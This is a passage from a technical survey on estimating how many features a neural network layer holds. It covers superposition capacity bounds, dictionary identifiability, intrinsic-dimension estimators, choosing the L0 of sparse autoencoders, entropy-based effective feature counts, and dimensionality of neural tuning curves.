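Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a single linear map to recover the values of all $n$ features to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, on every $k$-sparse input with values between $-1$ and 1. They prove that a width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough and that a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features, $k$, whereas it grows linearly if the values are recovered by sparse optimisation.

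A layer is wide enough for $n$ features if it can hold $n$ directions, no two of which overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, because $k$ active features then disturb a readout by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Random directions achieve this with about $4k^2 \ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. For a tolerance of 0.5 and two active features, 768 neurons are enough for about 160,000 features. With 50 active features, random directions need about 276,000 neurons for only 1,000 features, although 1,000 neurons would be enough if the directions were perpendicular.

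The harder part of the proof shows that no arrangement of features avoids the quadratic width requirement, even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one readout picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ of the other feature. Such pairs are then so common that some readout picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ of each of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these shift the readout in the same direction, so an input that activates those $k$ together causes an error above $\varepsilon$. The argument applies only when $n$ exceeds about $5k^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is 2.5 million features for $k = 50$ and a tolerance of 0.5.

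**Typical inputs.** The required width grows quadratically with the number of active features, $k$, because of inputs on which all the interference adds up in the same direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Fifty such overlaps with the same sign add up to 1.8, which is larger than a feature of strength 1. With random signs they mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{50/768} \approx 0.26$. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that for a fixed set of $k$ active features out of $n$, a width of order $k \log n$ is enough with high probability. Vompa argues that networks typically operate in this regime.

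Even typical interference can be too much for a simple decoder. Suppose our layer has 100,000 features in random directions, as the ceiling for $C = 2$ would allow, and a decoder reports a feature as active when its readout exceeds 0.5. With interference of 0.26, about 2.5% of inactive features cross that threshold, so the decoder would report about 2,500 inactive features as active, along with the 50 that really are.

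**ReLU thresholding.** Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a decoder for binary features that takes a weighted sum, adds a negative offset and applies a ReLU. It succeeds if the output is positive for exactly the active features. If each feature is active independently at random and the directions are evenly spread with low overlap, the decoder succeeds with high probability for up to about $d/\log n$ active features. The resulting ceiling on the number of features has the same exponential form as before, but the constant in the paper's guarantee is at least 8, which makes the guarantee vacuous for 50 active features and 768 neurons.

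If the decoder must succeed on every pattern of at most $k$ active features, the limit drops to about $\sqrt{d}$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test of this condition for any known set of directions. For each feature, add its $k$ largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its $k-1$ largest negative ones. The total must be less than the squared length of the feature's own direction. For equiangular tight frames, the limit is about $\sqrt{d}/2$ when features greatly outnumber neurons, or 14 active features for 768 neurons. This limit barely depends on the total number of features $n$, so it constrains $k$ rather than $n$.

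The table summarises these results, leaving out constants and the dependence on the tolerance.

| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | All $k$-sparse inputs | $k \log(n/k)$ |
| One linear map | All $k$-sparse inputs | Between $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ and $k^2 \log n$ |
| One linear map | A fixed set of active features, with high probability | $k \log n$ |
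| ReLU threshold | Random binary patterns, with high probability | $k \log n$ |
| ReLU threshold | All binary patterns with at most $k$ active features | $k^2$ for equiangular tight frames, $k^2 \log n$ for random directions |

Garg and colleagues also extend their lower bound to binary features and conclude that an offset and a nonlinearity do not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. This conclusion fits the last row of the table. Shi and colleagues, however, list the exact width for a linear map followed by a nonlinearity as an open problem.

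### Other counts that resemble a ceiling

High-dimensional spaces contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, which is a common argument for superposition, but the number of such directions doesn't tell us how many features a decoder can read when several are active together. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use guarantees at least $e^{d\mu^2/4}$ directions whose overlaps all stay below $\mu$. In 768 dimensions that is about 2,200 directions for an overlap of 0.2 and 32 million for 0.3. The formula does not contain $k$, the number of active features. With 50 active features, overlaps of up to 0.3 could add up to 15 times the signal of a single feature.

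Computing new features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that compute logical ANDs of pairs of sparse binary features. For a fixed number of active features, a layer of width $d$ can store exponentially many such outputs. But a constant-depth network design of that width can compute only on the order of $d^2/\log d$ of them if it must work for any chosen list of ANDs, in any order, because the network's roughly $d^2$ weights of limited precision must encode which outputs to compute. For 768 neurons, $d^2/\ln d$ is about 90,000. A network built for one particular list can sometimes compute more.

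Shi and colleagues assessed fifty open questions from earlier work and concluded that "How many features does a model have?" needs reformulating. They distinguished the number of features a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read together, the number a network can compute, and the width of a fitted dictionary, which is a training choice. For recoverable features, they proposed the packing degree, the number of features per neuron that a given type of decoder recovers to a given tolerance on a given distribution of inputs. They found no reported measurement of it for a trained network.

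### Why a ceiling is not an estimate

A network can have fewer features than the upper limit allows. The limit depends only on $d$, $k$ and $C$, so it is the same for the two layers compared earlier, which each have 100 neurons and five active features but have 1,000 and 10,000 features in total. It is about 110,000 features for $C = 2$ and over two billion for $C = 1$, so both layers are below it in either case.

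Trained networks may also arrange their features less efficiently than the theory allows. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared 40 matrices of directions from released models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a language model's own layers, with random matrices of the same shape. Once enough features are active, some feature can no longer be reliably detected by any linear readout with an offset. All 40 matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than their random counterparts.

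Even with the best linear readout, interference in the trained matrices was 1.006 to 1.20 times the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 1.0005 times for random ones. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came close to the minimum in all ten layers tested, so most of the excess seems to come from what the model learned. The failure point is a worst case for a single feature, and the typical feature may remain readable well beyond it. Still, an upper limit derived from random directions may be too high for a trained network.

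### When the data determine the number of features

The arrangement of the local pieces can determine $n$, even though their dimension does not. Suppose ten features have directions in a space of at least four dimensions, any four of these directions are linearly independent, and two features are active at a time. The data then fill 45 planes. Two planes that share a feature meet along that feature's line, and two planes that share none meet only at the origin. Each feature's line lies in nine planes, so we can identify all ten features from the lines where planes meet.

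Hillar and Sommer prove more generally that if the directions satisfy the spark condition, and a second dictionary of the same size produces the same $k$-dimensional subspaces, then the two dictionaries are identical except for the order and scaling of their directions. To prove this, they intersect subspaces that differ in one feature, which leaves subspaces of dimension $k-1$, and repeat until only lines remain.

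That theorem compares dictionaries of equal size, so $n$ must be known in advance. Garfinkle and Hillar remove this restriction by showing that, with enough suitable data, any dictionary that reproduces the data using at most $k$ directions per input must have at least $n$ directions. The number of features is then the size of the smallest such dictionary. Their theorem must limit the size of the dictionaries it covers, because a dictionary with one direction for every data point would reproduce any dataset.

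The known guarantees require very large datasets. One version from Hillar and Sommer requires $k+1$ random samples from every possible set of $k$ active features, which is about $5 \times 10^{13}$ samples for 1,000 features with five active.

Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data need not cover every combination, as long as every feature appears in the same number of combinations and the combinations containing a given feature have no other feature in common. For example, suppose 100 features are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, and each row and each column is one combination. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column, so 20 combinations are enough, out of about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible sets of ten.

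Using fewer combinations does not reduce the amount of data required, however, because the theorem requires many more samples from each one. An alternative dictionary might spread the samples from one combination over many different sets of its own directions, and the proof needs at least $k$ of those samples to fall in the same set. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the minimum is unknown. In simulations with small examples, Garfinkle and Hillar found that recovery almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the sample size that guarantees it.

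The active values must also vary enough for the samples from each combination to span its whole subspace. Purely binary features fail this condition.

If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. A dictionary that is slightly too large still contains most of the true directions. Suppose there are 1,000 features and each appears in five of the sampled combinations. A dictionary of 1,010 directions that fits the data must contain at least 960 of the true ones, up to noise. The guarantee disappears at 1,250 directions.

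Even if the dictionary is unique, a training method may not find it, and even checking the spark condition is computationally intractable in general. Some encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that Hillar and Sommer describe, which compressed small patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix and then learned a sparse code from the compressed data. The learned directions looked random, but correlating the code with the original patches revealed the same striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images.

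All of these results also depend on the sparsity limit $k$, the maximum number of directions each point may use. In the example of three lines in a plane, the smallest dictionary has three directions if $k = 1$. If $k = 2$, it has two, because any two independent directions in the plane reproduce all the data.

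## Tests on artificial data with a known number of features

Researchers who generate the data themselves know the number of features $n$, the number of active features $k$ and every feature direction, so they can check whether a counting method gives the right answer.

### Nearest neighbours on different pieces

TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel method estimate dimension from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) states that TwoNN assumes the points are drawn independently from one manifold, with a density that stays constant as far as the second neighbour. For this to hold in sparse data, a point's two nearest neighbours must lie on the same flat piece as the point, and so have exactly the same active features.

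With $n = 1{,}000$ features and $k = 10$ active at a time, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible supports. If all are equally likely, two random inputs share $k^2/n = 0.1$ active features on average. The table shows the expected number of inputs, out of a million, that share a given number of active features with one particular input.

| Active features shared | Expected number of inputs |
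|---|---|
| 0 | 904,000 |
| 1 | 92,000 |
| 2 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 82 |
| 4 | 1 |
| All 10 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |

The best match for an input therefore usually shares three or four of its ten active features. The nearest neighbours almost never lie on the same piece as the input, so the estimators measure distances between pieces.

The TwoNN estimate can be far from the true dimension when features are binary. Suppose each active feature has value 1 and all directions are perpendicular. The true local dimension is then 0. The squared distance between two inputs is the number of features active in one but not the other, so it takes only a few values and many neighbours are equally far away. For a single ratio $t$ between the second and first neighbour distances, *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the TwoNN estimate as $\ln 2 / \ln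 t$, which grows without limit as the two distances become equal. Fitting all the ratios together by maximum likelihood gives a dimension of about 135 for a sample of 100,000 inputs and about 34 for a million. The estimate depends on the sample size, and neither value is close to the local dimension, to $k$ or to $n$.

Equal distances also cause errors on much simpler data. *IdEst* (2026) tested both estimators on points spaced evenly along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. Neither recovered the correct dimension, and TwoNN's estimate diverged to infinity as the number of points grew. *Symmetry without a manifold* describes another case, the set of points obtained by applying every symmetry in a group to one starting point. TwoNN's assumption fails there because of the set's structure, not because the sample is too small.

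If active features have graded values, exact ties disappear, but the nearest neighbours still lie on other pieces. The distance between two inputs depends mostly on how many features they share and how strong the unshared ones are, so there is no reason to expect an estimate of 10.

The usual benchmarks would not reveal this problem. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) compares estimators on a standard set of manifolds, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators at different levels of noise, curvature and sample size. There seems to be no published benchmark on unions of many flat pieces. The closest work is probably *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation via Nearest Constrained Subspace Classifier* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which models each class of images as a finite union of flat pieces with a common dimension. It uses the dimension as a setting of an image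 classifier and does not count features.

Even on single manifolds, neighbour-based estimates fall too low as the dimension rises. *A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2025) reports that an estimator called ESS gave about 10, 17, 24 and 70 on four datasets, while Levina and Bickel's gave about 9, 14, 18 and 37. A newer estimator, from *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026), provably converges to the true dimension whatever distribution generated the data. But convergence is guaranteed only as the sample grows without limit, and with $10^{23}$ pieces, no feasible sample is large enough for neighbours to lie on the same piece.

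An estimator can succeed on artificial data with few features and still fail on data with a realistic number. Twenty features with two active at a time give only 190 possible pairs, so a sample of 100,000 inputs contains about 500 points for each pair. With that many points, an estimator could correctly return a local dimension of 2.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

In a toy network, we know the feature directions as well as the data. Elhage and colleagues used them to define the dimensionality of a feature:

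$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to unit length. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature $i$, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. Multiplying both by $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ gives the capacity formula introduced earlier, so the two formulas are equivalent.

A feature that the network doesn't represent has dimensionality 0, and two features of equal length in opposite directions each have dimensionality 1/2. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many features clustered at 1/2 and at other values that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for a triangle, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon.

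Elhage and colleagues observed that the dimensionalities add up to the width when the network packs its features efficiently. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give the width as an upper limit on the total. A short proof of the tighter limit mentioned earlier, the rank, uses the matrix $M = WW^\top$. The denominator in the capacity formula equals $w_i^\top M w_i$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

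$$\lVert w_i \rVert^4 \le \left(w_i^\top M w_i\right)\left(w_i^\top M^{+} w_i\right),$$

where $M^{+}$ is the inverse of $M$ on the space that the feature directions span. Dividing by $w_i^\top M w_i$ shows that $D_i$ is at most $w_i^\top M^{+} w_i$. Summing over all features gives

$$\sum_i D_i \le \operatorname{tr}(M^{+}M) = \operatorname{rank}(W) \le d.$$

Scherlis and colleagues argue that extra capacity should only reduce a network's loss, so training uses all the capacity available, and the total across features equals the network's width regardless of how many features there are. In their toy model, the most important features each get a full dimension, the least important get none, and the rest share the remaining dimensions.

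We could instead count the features whose dimensionality exceeds some threshold. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tried this on small networks with 20 neurons, treating features below 0.1 as possibly absent. In the most crowded case, with 160 features that were each active 1% of the time, every feature scored about 0.08, so using the threshold alone would have given a count of zero. But the squared lengths of the feature directions averaged 1.40, compared with 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, so the network did represent all 160.

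Part of the error comes from Bal's printed formula, which omits the rescaling of $w_i$ to unit length. Restoring it multiplies the scores by the squared length of $w_i$, which raises them to about 0.11. This is just above the threshold and matches what 160 random directions in 20 dimensions would give. Without the rescaling, the limit on the sum of the scores no longer holds. For inputs in which every feature is active, Bal's results class all 160 features as having their own dimension, which would take at least 144 dimensions.

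A fixed threshold would not work even with the correct formula, because the average dimensionality is at most $d/n$. With more than 200 features in 20 dimensions, some must have a dimensionality below 0.1 however well the network represents them. In a layer of 768 neurons with 100,000 features, the average is at most 0.008.

The length of the directions, which Guo and colleagues used for their count, is a better guide to how many features a toy network represents. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the fraction of features represented was 1 under strong superposition and close to the ratio of width to the number of features under weak superposition.

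Toy networks also need enough training before anyone counts their features. When Bal trained networks with 20 features and 20 neurons for 1,500 steps, about 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition at the highest sparsity, although 20 neurons are enough to represent 20 features without it. After 8,000 steps, none were in superposition. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

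### Finding the right L0

A sparse autoencoder's L0 would equal the average number of active features if each latent matched one feature, but L0 depends on a choice made in training. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested what happens when that choice is wrong.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiments used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest latent activations across a batch of inputs, so the trainer can set the average L0 exactly. The first dataset had five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. On average, two features were active, and one feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for those four features each included some of the feature they tended to occur with, even though training had started from the correct solution.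 When the correlations were negative, the latents included a negative amount of that feature, and when there was no correlation, they didn't mix the features.

A low L0 causes mixing because the SAE is trained to reconstruct its inputs accurately. If it can use too few latents per input, it reconstructs better when one latent stands for several features that often occur together. In an example from the paper, feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, features A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE may use only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4. A latent that mixes A and B in a ratio of 3 to 2 reconstructs both groups imperfectly, but its average squared error is 0.154.

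Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for perpendicular features and a simplified SAE. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

A larger test used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0. Comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity, a common way to evaluate SAEs, would therefore have favored the incorrect SAE over the true dictionary.

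Lowering the L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training still led the SAE to the correct features. Raising it from 2 to 11 did not, because the SAE kept many of the mixtures it had learned at first.

**Detecting the right value.** When one feature leaks into many latents, the latents' directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary directions $v_i$:

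$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(v_i, v_j)\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents. The trainer fits SAEs with a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. With 50 features in 100 dimensions, the minimum was at an L0 of 11, the true value. It stayed near 11 with 50 features in 40 dimensions, where the feature directions had to overlap. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, also had their minimum at the true value. Their L0 stayed near 11 by itself over a wide range of penalties.

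So under these conditions, an SAE with enough latents for every feature can recover $k$ from data alone. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the minimum moved to an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The method finds the best L0 for a given dictionary, and this equals $k$ only if the dictionary has room for all the features. We would already need some idea of $n$ to know whether it does.

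Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the method to two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using SAEs with 32,768 latents. The true features of these models are unknown, so they tested the SAEs by how well a simple classifier could solve more than 100 classification tasks from a few latents. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classification was best near that point. Most publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

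This difference affects the compressed-sensing upper limit on the number of features. In a layer with 2,304 coordinates, like Gemma-2-2b's, raising $k$ from 100 to 200 lowers that limit by a factor of about 50,000 if the constant $C$ is 1.

The value of 200 is approximate. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a long stretch. In another Gemma layer, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the method better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding an exact optimum. The best L0 is lower for a narrow dictionary, so the models may also have more than 200 active features per token.

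Perpendicular features are an easy case. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates large, harder artificial datasets with overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its features include correlations, hierarchies and very uneven frequencies. Its SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so they could not recover all the features. Some used the interference between true directions to improve their reconstructions without recovering those directions.

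Shi and colleagues also report a later result by Chanin, in which the dictionary directions best matched the true ones at one L0 and the pattern of active latents best matched the true pattern at another. So even with known features, the right L0 can depend on whether we want the SAE to recover the directions or the pattern of activity.

Matching directions can also give a misleading count. One of Bal's toy networks represented 22 of its 32 input features in eight dimensions. A 128-latent SAE with an L0 of 4 had a latent closely aligned with each of the 22, but one with an L0 of 13 recovered only about 11% of them. Two pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Because the matching score ignores sign, a single latent in the first SAE matched both features in each pair, although it was active for only one of them. For that SAE, counting matched features gives 22, counting the latents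 they match gives at most 20, and counting the whole dictionary gives 128.

### Effective features

Counting latents treats one that is active once in a million tokens the same as one that is active constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead weight latents by how much the network uses them. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

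$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If 1,000 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 1,000. Unequal shares lower $F$, and it cannot exceed the number of latents that are ever active. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons and interpret a result above 1 as superposition.

The participation ratio belongs to the same family of measures, but it squares the shares, so it gives rare features even less weight. The table lists the values both measures would have for a perfect SAE with exactly one latent per feature, with the participation ratio computed from the shares.

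| Shares | True number of features | $F$ | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Falling as $1/i$ | 1,000 | 180 | 34 |
| Falling as $1/i$ | 10,000 | 740 | 58 |
| Falling as $1/i^2$ | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Falling as $1/i^2$ | 10,000 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

$F$ can exceed the number of neurons, unlike the participation ratio of the activations. It can therefore distinguish a layer with 1,000 features from one with 10,000 even if both have 100 neurons, as long as the SAE has found the right features and neither layer uses them too unevenly.

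Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks to pass 20 features through five neurons, varying how sparse the features were. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each network's activations. The resulting measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

This encouraging result shows that the SAE step mostly preserves differences between networks. It does not test the measure against a known number of features, because every network received the same 20 features and the reference was itself a measure of how strongly the network's weights represented them. A correlation also doesn't detect errors in scale, since a measure that always returned half the true number would have a correlation of 1.

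**Larger dictionaries.** If $F$ measures a property of the network, it should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small tasks, each with four bits of input. They varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range, apparently because the SAE split single features into ever finer ones. A penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether.

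A plateau is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful count, because its height depends on the SAE's settings. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ to compare networks measured in the same way. For example, $F$ fell by up to half when they trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons.

Bereska and colleagues made a partial exception for two simple algorithmic tasks. Networks that reversed or sorted short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. When they compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than that, $F$ fell along with the dimension and performance eventually collapsed. The absolute number may be meaningful here, but these networks also showed no superposition, so a global linear dimension might have been similar.

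Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem does not support this interpretation, because it gives the average number of bits needed to identify one item drawn from a known distribution. For 1,000 equally likely items, that is about 10 bits, which ten on-off neurons could hold, whereas $F$ is 1,000. The theorem also assumes that exactly one item occurs at a time, while a network usually has many features active at once, with graded values.

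Simple examples show that $F$ can be too low or too high. Suppose two features vary independently, and one accounts for 99% of the total activation. Then $F$ is about 1.06, but reading both features without interference takes two perpendicular directions, and so two neurons. In an example from the paper, a network has 1,000 features but an $F$ of only 50 because most are rarely active. Fifty neurons have room for only 50 perpendicular directions, so many of the 1,000 features would have to overlap and would interfere with each other, though perhaps rarely.

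If only one of 1,000 equally common features is active at a time, $F$ is 1,000, although two neurons are enough for an ideal decoder without noise. When all shares are equal and every feature must have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, $F$ equals the required number of neurons, which is also the number of features.

Bereska and colleagues also considered using the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix, but rejected this because they expected its rank to be at most the number of neurons. That limit applies to the activations and the SAE's reconstructions, but the rank of the latents' covariance can exceed it because the latents pass through a ReLU. For example, a single neuron that takes positive and negative values can drive two latents, one for each sign, whose covariance matrix has rank 2. However, the rank would largely reflect how many latents the trainer chose.

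Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to a small language model, Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for layers of width 512. $F$ was highest in the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and lowest in its attention blocks, which move information between tokens. $F$ rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before a final drop.

The peak was in MLP layer 1, where about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, about 11 times its width, but a figure caption gives 10,000, about 20 times its width. Either number would be a lower bound on the number of features if each latent matched a different feature, but the true number could be lower than both if the SAE split some features into several latents.

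The paper compares the early peak with similar peaks in published estimates of intrinsic dimension. But Schulte and Rügamer proved that in almost all standard networks the true dimension cannot rise this way, so the early peak resembles only the peaks in the estimates.

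## Evidence from brain recordings and models of neural tuning

In the brain, the joint activity of a group of neurons often spans more dimensions than the number of variables driving it. For example, the direction an animal is facing is a single variable, but it drives many neurons, and their joint activity can span many dimensions. The local dimension then equals the number of variables, while the global dimension can be far higher. Superposition is the opposite case, in which a layer has more features than its activity has dimensions.

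### One variable, many neurons

A tuning curve describes how a neuron's firing rate depends on a variable. De and Chaudhuri study populations in which all neurons share one tuning curve, shifted so that each neuron prefers a different value. In their simplest example, the variable $x$ is circular, like a compass heading, and runs from 0 to 1 around the circle. Neuron $i$ prefers the value $\alpha_i$ and fires at the rate

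$$y_i(x) = A \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\alpha_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x-\alpha_i$ is measured the shorter way around the circle, and $\sigma$ is the tuning width as a fraction of the full circle. As $x$ goes around the circle once, the activity vector traces a closed curve, whose local dimension is 1.

If the tuning is narrow, this curve is strongly bent. When $x$ moves by several tuning widths, the active neurons stop firing and others start. Each neuron has its own axis in activity space, so the curve keeps turning in new directions.

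To count these directions, De and Chaudhuri first average the product of two neurons' firing rates over all values of $x$. For two neurons whose preferred values are $\delta$ apart, the result is

$$C(\delta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the preferred values are evenly spaced, each row of the covariance matrix is the row above it shifted by one neuron. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the circle, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of a row. A wave with $p$ cycles has the eigenvalue

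$$\lambda_p \propto \exp\left(-4\pi^2\sigma^2p^2\right), \qquad p = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

Negative values of $p$ appear because each wave comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine.

The eigenvalues themselves form a bell curve over $p$, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$. In any bell curve, 95% of the total lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The number of components that hold 95% of the variance is therefore about

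$$L_{0.95} \approx \frac{2 \times 1.96}{2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma} \approx \frac{0.44}{\sigma}.$$

This gives 2.2 components for broad tuning with $\sigma = 0.2$ and 5.9 for narrower tuning with $\sigma = 0.075$. The calculation leaves the mean firing rates in the data, although researchers usually subtract them first. Subtracting them removes the $p = 0$ term, and adding up the remaining eigenvalues one by one gives 2 components for the broad tuning and 6 for the narrower tuning. The activity of the broadly tuned population therefore traces an almost flat ring. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a single variable would spread over about 44 dimensions. The participation ratio grows in the same way as tuning narrows, and is about $0.40/\sigma$.

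### Sparse tuning and the uncertainty principle

Narrow tuning leads to high linear dimension whether or not the tuning curves are bell-shaped, because a narrow function always has a wide Fourier transform. De and Chaudhuri use two versions of this uncertainty principle. In the first, if each neuron covaries with only $K$ of the $N$ neurons, counting itself, the covariance matrix has at least $N/K$ nonzero eigenvalues. With 1,000 neurons and $K = 20$, it has at least 50.

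The second version allows small values. If a share $a$ of each row's total lies in $K$ entries, it takes at least $abN/K$ eigenvalues to account for a share $b$ of the variance. If both shares are 90%, that means at least 41 components in the same example. Both versions also cover neurons that respond to several separate ranges of the variable, because neither requires a tuning curve with a single peak.

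"Sparse" here means that each neuron responds to only a small part of the variable's range. In models of superposition, it means that each feature is rarely active. The only feature here is the variable itself, which is always active because it always has a value.

Sharp edges in a tuning curve also raise the linear dimension, even if the tuning is broad. In *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) describe a model network in which activity circulates around a ring of neurons and each neuron is on for exactly half of the cycle. With infinitely many neurons, the eigenvalues come in equal pairs, which account for 81%, 9%, 3.2% and ever smaller shares of the variance. The participation ratio is 3, but nine components are needed to capture 95% of the variance, and infinitely many to capture all of it.

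The phase of the cycle alone specifies the state of this network, so Schmutz and colleagues give its intrinsic dimension as 1. In a large network, however, an estimator based on distances would return 2, because the switching makes the distance between two nearby states grow with the square root of their phase difference. Halving the radius around a point therefore leaves a quarter as many data points within it. The two usual definitions of intrinsic dimension agree only when activity changes smoothly with the variable.

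### Several variables

For $D$ circular variables, each neuron prefers a combination of values. The waves then have a number of cycles along each variable, and the eigenvalue depends on the combined length of that list:

$$\lambda_{p_1,\dots,p_D} \propto \exp\left(-4\pi^2\sigma^2\left(p_1^2+\dots+p_D^2\right)\right)$$

Each eigenvalue corresponds to a point on a $D$-dimensional grid, and the points for the largest eigenvalues are closest to the origin. To capture 95% of the variance, we need every grid point within a radius that grows roughly as $\sqrt{D}/\sigma$. The number of points within that radius is about the volume of a $D$-dimensional ball, so the linear dimension grows exponentially with $D$.

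The table uses this volume to approximate the linear dimension for a tuning width of 0.1.

| Variables (local dimension) | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 130 |
| 4 | 710 |
| 8 | 600,000 |

The last row is consistent with the linear dimension above $6 \times 10^5$ that De and Chaudhuri report for eight variables. A population needs at least that many neurons to have that dimension, so in a recording of 10,000 neurons the measured dimension would mainly reflect the number of neurons recorded.

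Exponential growth does not require sparse tuning either. De and Chaudhuri also analyse neurons whose firing rate is a product of one factor per variable, as when attention multiplies a neuron's response to a stimulus. If the variables are independent and the neurons cover all combinations of tuning, each eigenvalue of the population is a product of one eigenvalue per variable, so the participation ratios multiply too. Eight variables with a participation ratio of 2 each would give the population a participation ratio of $2^8 = 256$.

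The growth comes from neurons that respond to combinations of variables. If each neuron's firing rate were a sum of separate responses to each variable, the linear dimensions would add rather than multiply, so eight variables that each need four dimensions would need at most 32 in total.

### When the linear dimension stays low

These derivations assume that the variables and the neurons' preferred values cover their ranges evenly, and that firing rates contain no noise. Most violations of these assumptions don't change the conclusion. Noise only adds dimensions, and extra neurons at special locations, such as the place cells that cluster around rewards, either raise the linear dimension or leave it unchanged.

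The exponential growth breaks down only when tuning is so broad that each neuron responds substantially to every value of the variables. De and Chaudhuri expect only a modest gap between linear and intrinsic dimension for head-direction cells, which have broad tuning and encode one variable. They expect a much larger gap for hippocampal place cells, which can respond to less than 1% of a large environment.

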